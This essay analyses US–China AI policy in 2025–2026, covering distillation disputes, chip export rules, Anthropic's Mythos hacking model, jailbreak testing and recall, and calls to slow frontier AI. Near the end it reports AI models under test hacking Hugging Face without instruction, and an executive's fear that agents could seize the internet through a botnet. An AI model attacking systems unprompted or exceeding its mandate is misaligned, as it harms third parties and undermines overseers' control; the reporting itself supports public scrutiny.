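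Chhabra also asked the Senate not to allow sales of the H200, a much faster chip than the H20. Six days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

### Copies of American models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Someone can also distill a competitor's model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers, but American AI companies forbid this in their terms of service. When reports in January 2025 suggested that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, Amodei said he had not looked closely at the evidence.

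A year later, on February 23, 2026, Anthropic itself accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicitly copying American models. According to TechRadar, it warned that foreign labs that did this could remove the safeguards and pass the models' abilities to their countries' armies and intelligence services. In April the White House accused China of copying on an "industrial scale". The State Department then sent a cable naming the same three companies, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

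The argument about safeguards is plausible. A copy can learn skills from a model's answers, but it does not acquire the separate filters that American companies use to screen questions and replies, and its owner decides whether to train it to refuse harmful requests. The danger therefore depends on what the owner does. CAISI's results for R1 and GLM-5.2 show that Chinese developers make different choices, and an owner could leave out safeguards just as easily without copying another company's model. If missing safeguards are the problem, governments should test for them, whatever data a company trained on.

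Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and American technology shares fell again. Six days later, Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported that the White House had accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create K3. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the chips were allegedly in Thailand. He also said a joint American and British assessment had put K3 about six months behind American models in hacking ability, while Moonshot claimed it was comparable to the best of them.

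China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. DW reported that Beijing called the threats of sanctions and bans "technological bullying". DW also quoted Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, who attributed much of Kimi's success to the talent, infrastructure and resources Moonshot had put into it.

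Only Anthropic and the government have seen most of the evidence. In 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that a copied model has similar mannerisms to the original and that he would like a statistical way to measure the likeness. Outsiders could try this with K3 and Fable, because K3 is free to download and Anthropic sells access to Fable. A likeness would not prove copying, since the internet contains a lot of text that Claude wrote and any company may have trained on it, but a careful comparison would give the public more evidence than an accusation and a denial.

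### From the 2028 paper to the chip rule

Anthropic had set out its fullest case in May, in its paper on two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the lead growing. Democracies set the rules for AI, and China has reasons to cooperate. In the second, the United States does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's government uses them for surveillance and hacking, and Chinese companies sell cheap AI to much of the world.

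The paper uses safety findings to support the first scenario. Anthropic repeated CAISI's figures of 94 and 8 percent and reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results the year before. It argued that in a close race, companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments become afraid to regulate. This is a serious argument, and it is nearly the opposite of the one Vice President JD Vance and Senator Ted Cruz had made, because a country with a secure lead can accept rules.

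The 2026 paper makes three recommendations: tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines, action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI. In 2025 Amodei had spoken of using perhaps six months of a two-year lead for safety. The paper describes "breathing room" for democracies to set rules, but does not propose that American companies slow down for any length of time. A separate plan first paired export controls with a slowdown in September 2026.

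After Kimi K3's release, officials considered restrictions beyond those on chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List, a government blacklist, were "on the table" for companies that stole technology through distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) explains that American companies often need a licence to supply companies on the list. Axios reported that listing Chinese AI labs would also effectively cut off American access to them.

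Bessent also said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing Chinese models would be a big problem for researchers, who can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones.

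Seventy-seven organizations signed a letter on July 24 urging Washington not to restrict open models, according to PPC Land. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the text of the letter, compares open models to open-source software, which now runs most of the internet and many military systems. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the signers. That week, OpenAI had been warning officials about powerful open models, though it publishes one itself.

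Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its own products. Amodei answered three days later that the company had "never advocated" for one, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In his full reply, Anthropic asked for chip controls, an end to large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He said the tests were needed because a capable model might quickly help somebody turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences could take years.

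The largest concrete result was a US rule on remote access to chips. Chinese companies had used chips they could not buy by renting them in other countries. Anthropic's 2028 paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in Southeast Asian data centres, because US law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the new rule, which took effect on November 19 and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

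The rule could slow Chinese labs considerably. The Business Times (November 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. The Washington Sun (December 2026) reported that, as of December 3, lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill and seeking Trump's approval.

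Anthropic had asked for limits on remote access in both the 2025 testimony and the 2028 paper, but that does not show it caused the rule. A House committee had unanimously approved a bill on the same subject in April 2025, before the testimony or the paper. Chung, who supported that bill, wanted a licensing system partly so that American companies could rent computing power to China instead of selling it chips. A company can cut off a customer's remote access in an emergency but cannot take back a chip it has sold. How much the rule slows Chinese labs will therefore depend on which licences the government grants.

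### Protecting a company and reducing a danger

American companies with closed models benefit when the US government restricts their Chinese competitors. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that many companies preferred Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive ones from Anthropic or OpenAI. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes American labs losing tens of billions of dollars to build models that open-model developers, mainly Chinese, then copied and made cheap. Anthropic also buys very large numbers of chips, so it may benefit when Chinese companies cannot bid for them. That restriction also reduces Nvidia's sales and protects Huawei from its strongest competitor.

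The findings can be true regardless of how they were used. DeepSeek's safeguards were weak in tests by a competitor, a university team and the government. A chip shortage probably does delay the most capable Chinese models, which reduces danger for a while if those models would have had poor safeguards. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly found Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but warned that restrictions might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

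The measures could also increase danger. Chinese labs that expect Washington to cut them off have less reason to adopt American safety practices or let outsiders test their models. Worse, Nathan Sears's theory predicts that once leaders see the other country as the threat, they stop treating the technology as a threat. Anthropic answers that China will negotiate more seriously with a stronger rival. The American atomic monopoly did not have that effect on Stalin in the 1946 talks, but this is weak evidence because it is a single case and the talks faced many other obstacles.

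If a restriction is meant to address missing safeguards rather than protect American companies, it should also apply to an American model with the same fault, and a Chinese company that fixes the fault should be able to escape it. GLM-5.2 provides limited evidence on the second point. It resisted hijacking better than earlier Chinese models, but neither the chip rule nor the threatened sanctions offer a company better treatment for that kind of improvement. The chip controls are meant to limit Chinese capabilities in general, so they should be judged by whether those capabilities fall behind and whether Americans use the extra time to make their own models safer.

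The administration's readiness to bargain over these controls also makes it hard to believe that it regarded them mainly as protection against unsafe AI, even though a government can reasonably weigh one danger against another. It held back from blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to TechRadar. Chung describes how it suspended another blacklist rule for a year in return for a pause in Chinese controls on rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need.

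The best evidence of a company's motives is whether it accepts rules that cost it money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving businesses majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they were located. This meant giving up customers, though it also made Claude harder to copy. In 2026 it endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests of frontier models every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a later version without those requirements. Anthropic may have expected to pass such tests more easily than its competitors, but the bill, unlike any of the measures against China, would have let outsiders check Anthropic's models as well as theirs.

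## Claude Mythos and the June 2026 executive order

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. Anthropic had built the model, run the first tests and written the warning itself. Outsiders therefore had to decide how far to believe a company about the power of its own product, as they had with OpenAI seven years earlier.

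In February 2019 OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Some researchers accused it of seeking publicity and complained that nobody could check how dangerous the model was without access to it. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. Before it released the full model in November, two students at Brown University published their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay had worked or that there had been little to fear. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, helped make GPT-2.

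Officials had also seen frightening demonstrations of hacking before. In March 2007 engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by computer in a government test called Aurora, and CNN showed the video that September. Many people feared that hackers could black out a country, but the test proved only that they could destroy machinery. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that talk of digital catastrophe was threat inflation like that before the Iraq war. They wrote that the government should declassify its evidence, because the public could not see it and contractors stood to gain. In December 2015 hackers did cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but the outage lasted a few hours and was much smaller than the disasters that had been predicted.

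### What Anthropic claimed and who got the model

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system famous for its security, was 27 years old. Another went undetected for 16 years in widely used video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic wrote that the model had found nearly all of these flaws, and turned many into working attacks, without human guidance.

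Anthropic described only flaws that developers had already repaired. For many of the unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that would let it prove later that it had known the details in April.

Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, including some who would take less care. It wanted the people who maintain important software to find and repair the flaws first, so it gave them the model under a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that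 maintain open-source software, and promised a public report within 90 days.

In this announcement, Anthropic argued that the model's hacking skills made it more important for America and allied countries to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. It said governments should help maintain that lead as well as assess and reduce the risks, but it did not ask for a law or compulsory tests. Anthropic therefore gave officials an argument for speed along with the warning, and anyone who later cited Mythos as a reason for American leadership was repeating the company's own argument.

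According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2. Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

### What outsiders could confirm

Most people who doubted these claims could not use the model. *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, quotes a sceptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that Anthropic was praising a powerful model that others could not evaluate.

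The British government's AI Security Institute was able to test the model and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73 percent of the time at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task, taking over the whole network in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

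The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment.

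On June 11, Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, published the fullest outside review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguishes finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two skills that people had often confused. To measure the second skill, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval, 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI also noted that Mythos Preview had later completed the British institute's industrial simulation in three of ten attempts, when every other model had failed.

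These results conflicted with reports that the two companies were level. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had reported in May that outside tests put GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, on a par with Mythos at both skills. According to Epoch AI, the confusion over GPT-5.5 arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and because several of the tests were too easy to separate the best models.

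It was much harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic's free credits had paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. A start-up called AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had shown off. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

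The best evidence against a leap in capability came from curl, heavily audited software that transfers data over the internet. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers, although the model had not found any entirely new kind of flaw.

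Anthony Grieco of Cisco, a Glasswing partner, says in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that Mythos scans code much faster and helps experienced staff reduce false alarms. Epoch AI also found fewer false alarms and better judgements of how serious a flaw was. Since somebody has to check every report, this could save defenders a lot of work.

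Outsiders confirmed that Mythos Preview was a large advance in turning known flaws into attacks, but not that it was a comparable advance in finding flaws or that it could defeat a well-defended network. A test that gave old and new models the same code and the same budget would help to settle the question about finding flaws, but Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding them in source code that was still hard enough for the best models. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was "50/50" on that question, although his podcast had put out a worried video about the model days after the announcement. Epoch AI thought the abilities were not just hype, and that if everyone had them, developers would need to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

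### From the Treasury to a cancelled ceremony

Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that on the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, and that Canadian officials met with Canadian banks that Friday. The Washington meeting was less dramatic than it sounded, since most of the executives were in town for other reasons.

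The administration also wanted to use the model. On April 17 Amodei went to the White House for a meeting that both sides described warmly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Relations had been bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

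By the end of April, the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to offer Mythos to 120 companies (The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026)). The reported reason was that Anthropic did not have enough computing power. Anthropic denied this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) and said it was working with the government on cybersecurity and "America's lead in the AI race".

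For a few weeks it looked as though the administration might regulate AI models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested approving them the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Officials drafted a much milder order, which would have let developers choose to show the government their most capable models 90 days before release.

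The White House had invited the heads of the main AI companies to a signing of the order on May 21, but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement, slow American companies and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Another source said he just hated regulation and saw the order as something "doomers" wanted.

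Supporters of the 2025 moratorium had used the same argument against state laws. Trump and Sacks treated the response to the danger as the threat, and did not argue that America must build faster because Mythos was dangerous. Trump's supporters were divided. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others from Trump's movement had asked for mandatory tests of advanced models.

### The order and the memorandum

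Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It begins by attributing American leadership in AI partly to a refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and promises to strengthen the country's "global AI dominance".

Most of the order is about defence. Trump told agencies to protect their networks and to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. He asked the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that would work with companies to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. These measures fit Anthropic's April warning that defenders needed to repair software before attackers caught up.

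The order is less strict about the models themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may let officials help choose those partners. A company that declines faces no penalty. The order also states that it does not authorize any compulsory licence or permit for new models. Sacks praised it for this, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

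CSIS traced the order to Mythos but doubted the order would change much, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine their models before release. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, disagreed and thought the administration was moving away from a fairly hands-off approach to companies. Both have a point, since the administration's 2025 Action Plan had already called for testing frontier models for national security risks, but the order added a classified NSA process, which companies were free to ignore.

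On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum that openly calls for faster adoption of AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which replaces a Biden memorandum on the same subject, tells agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers to using AI. It also tells them to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, switch off or alter an AI system the military relies on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy.

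The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a former NSA official more favourably described the memorandum as a way to manage the government's dependence on technology it cannot build itself. The memorandum orders new testing methods and research on keeping AI systems controllable.

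There is little evidence that a warning about hacking led to this memorandum's order to speed up. Trump did not mention Mythos or its hacking abilities in it, and the rules about companies that can disable a system fit the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic much better than the warning. His administration already wanted faster military use of AI before April.

### What Amodei asked for

Later in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more than the company had in April. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview "proves beyond doubt" that AI models matter strategically, and that biological risks might soon follow. He explained that Anthropic had until then mostly supported laws requiring developers to publish their safety practices, because nobody knew enough about the dangers to write good rules. Now he wanted an agency like the one that certifies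 aircraft, or private testers working under government inspection.

Amodei thanked the administration for its order and was asking it to go further, which it had not yet had a chance to refuse. The table compares his main proposals with the two directives and with what the government did by the end of June.

| Amodei's proposal | The government's position |
|---|---|
| Compulsory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three | Voluntary access for up to 30 days, and a classified test of hacking ability only |
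| Power to block or reverse a release over those four dangers, with protection against favouritism | No licences or permits, but officials used export law to take two models offline |
| Security standards to stop people stealing models | Partnerships with companies that want help |
| Prompt reports of serious safety incidents | No requirement |
| Tighter controls on chips for rival countries | In neither directive |

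Washington gave Amodei very little by the standard of this essay, but it did fairly well by that of the April announcement. Anthropic had asked in April for help reducing the risks and keeping America's lead, and the order offered some help with the risks and a great deal of language about the lead. A company that wants binding rules would do better to ask for them on the same day it issues an alarming warning.

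Amodei wanted strict tests for AI models but faster approval of the drugs that AI helps to discover. He also wanted democracies to stay ahead and deny chips to their adversaries, so the essay combines restraint at home with competition abroad, as his earlier writing on China had.

### Release, recall and return

On June 9, after keeping Mythos Preview from the public for two months, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 passes requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards. Both new models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

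Testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards altogether, and did not find one. The British institute made progress towards one in a brief test. A week before the release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for such a release. Outside testing had been going on for weeks, so that statement was probably out of date when it was published. Still, it gave people a reason to ask whether Anthropic had chosen the release date out of caution or to meet a launch schedule.

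On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not comply without switching both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials gave no details in writing and seemed worried about a jailbreak. According to the company, the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other models on sale could also find. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether Anthropic was right.

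Ten days after Trump's order ruled out compulsory permits, his administration recalled a commercial product under export law. Anthropic said it still believed the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this in May, arguing that scrapping a modest, orderly review would leave officials to improvise under pressure and probably overreach.

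The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back the next day. In return for what Bove calls a truce, Anthropic promised to let federal officials test future models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By July the administration therefore had something close to pre-release review of the two leading companies' models, but it had obtained this through private requests and an export ban. Anthropic hoped the new arrangements would become the basis for industry-wide rules.

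### Whether the danger was marketing

Sam Altman of OpenAI accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell a shelter for $100 million, but only to selected customers. He conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. Altman was criticizing a competitor, and OpenAI had itself withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Soon after his remarks, it also offered its new hacking model to a selected group. Anthropic was giving away $100 million of free use, not charging that amount as his analogy implied.

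But he was right that a company can profit by describing its product as dangerously powerful. Banks' security departments want to try a hacking tool that frightens the Treasury. Anthropic's announcement included benchmark charts, a price list and the names of famous partners, as an ordinary product launch would.

*The Myths of Mythos*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, blames part of the alarm on a publicity campaign "intended to support regulatory capture". It adds that the major intelligence powers have probably had similar abilities for years and that Mythos only makes those abilities cheaper. But the lower cost is a large part of the danger, because it could let criminals rent abilities that only a few spy agencies had before.

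Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company interested only in money would have sold the model. Anthropic instead turned away everyone outside Glasswing for two months and gave its partners free use. This is decent evidence of sincerity, but the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. Free credits cost a company less than their list price. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone, as the White House reportedly believed in April. The company denied this at the time, but in June it warned that demand for Fable 5 would be very high, and it intended to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once there was enough capacity.

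The delay did give defenders time, and the partners found their 10,000 serious flaws before anyone could buy a model of this class. But Anthropic wrote that checking and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck. It did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had repaired by June 2. That number would show more clearly how much the two-month delay improved safety.

The charge of regulatory capture, that Anthropic wanted rules to keep out its competitors, fits the outcome poorly. The resulting scheme was voluntary, and Anthropic's own best products were banned for eighteen days. A compulsory testing law might still favour large companies one day, but in June the developers who did not want such a law prevailed by invoking competition with China.

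Anthropic gained in other ways. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, though nobody can say how much of that it owed to Mythos. It was also preparing to go public, which gave it good reason to make peace with a government that could switch off its products. The Treasury and the NSA gained new roles. Glasswing partners got an early look at their own weaknesses, which smaller firms outside the programme did not, and under the June order officials may help decide who gets access next. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the review, warned that this would let the government use a secret test to favour some companies over others. In October Anthropic opened an expanded scheme that lets security professionals apply for three levels of access, but the company still decides who qualifies.

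## The call to slow AI development and Washington's answer, September–December 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, but the models had attacked the company without being told to.

A public letter had already urged the industry to prepare to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the improvement of the most capable models if necessary. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the hacking alarmed people who had been debating whether such preparations made sense.

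On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his posts on X, the first of which had 172 million views by the middle of the month. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), he wanted a pause in development.

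### What Amodei proposed

Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for something milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of AI agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

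His plan had three steps, which he did not think anyone had to take strictly in order.

1. Embedded evaluators. Each leading company gives a team of outsiders the kind of continuing access that its employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
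2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that parts of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

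Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He believed an extra year or two of work on the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

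Amodei did not want China to use that time to catch up. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). He also wanted it to stop smuggling, remote use of American chips, and distillation. He predicted that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

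Government assessments earlier in the year had put leading Chinese models only six to eight months behind American ones. If American companies delayed the most dangerous models by a year or two and Chinese companies carried on as before, China would be ahead by the end of the delay. The plan works only if chip controls slow Chinese companies at least as much as pacing slows American ones, or if China agrees to slow down too. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

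The debate coach and education writer Stefan Bauschard agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complained that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without explaining how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, or why manufacturing, energy and alliances would count for so little. He also asked why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all three, anyone should assume the United States would still control it. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a race had the same weakness.

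Two of Amodei's competitors endorsed him that weekend. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, replied "Dario is right" within hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government to help with international coordination. Sixteen months earlier he had asked the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down".

### How Washington, Europe and Beijing responded

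President Donald Trump replied on September 14 in a series of social media posts. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him calling the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax. He wrote that there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". In his view, the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to The Straits Times, he said he wanted to keep the country's lead because "whoever wins AI wins".

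Technology shares had slipped that morning. In the afternoon, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, while Huang was being interviewed in front of thousands of technology executives and investors. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump assured them over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang had also described the risks as overblown, and his company sells chips that a slowdown would make less valuable.

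Other politicians were more measured but used the same argument. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not impose a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies held accountable for what they created, as long as the United States stayed ahead. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Coxon had asked for a pause, but Amodei had not, so Johnson and the Europeans were rejecting something the industry's leaders had not proposed.

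In Beijing, the commerce ministry treated the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony", Stan reports. Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, called it a "Cold War playbook" and said Amodei's real aim was to hold back China's AI industry. In an interview with the newspaper, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running".

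Trump said the plan would please China, while China called it an attack. Each described only one of the plan's effects. Slower American development would help Chinese companies catch up, but tighter chip controls would hold them back. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, and the worry was reasonable given the small American lead. But Trump did not weigh the two effects against each other. China's public anger is weak evidence against his claim that it was happy, since a government can denounce export controls while privately hoping that its rival slows down.

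Amodei had described AI as a danger to everyone and China as a danger to the United States, trying to combine the two narratives that Nathan Sears thought compete for leaders' attention. Sears's theory predicts that great powers seldom hold on to both, and leaders in Washington and Beijing responded mainly to the national one. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, told Global Times that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary business. That may be why a Chinese ministry answered an essay on an executive's personal website as if it were American policy.

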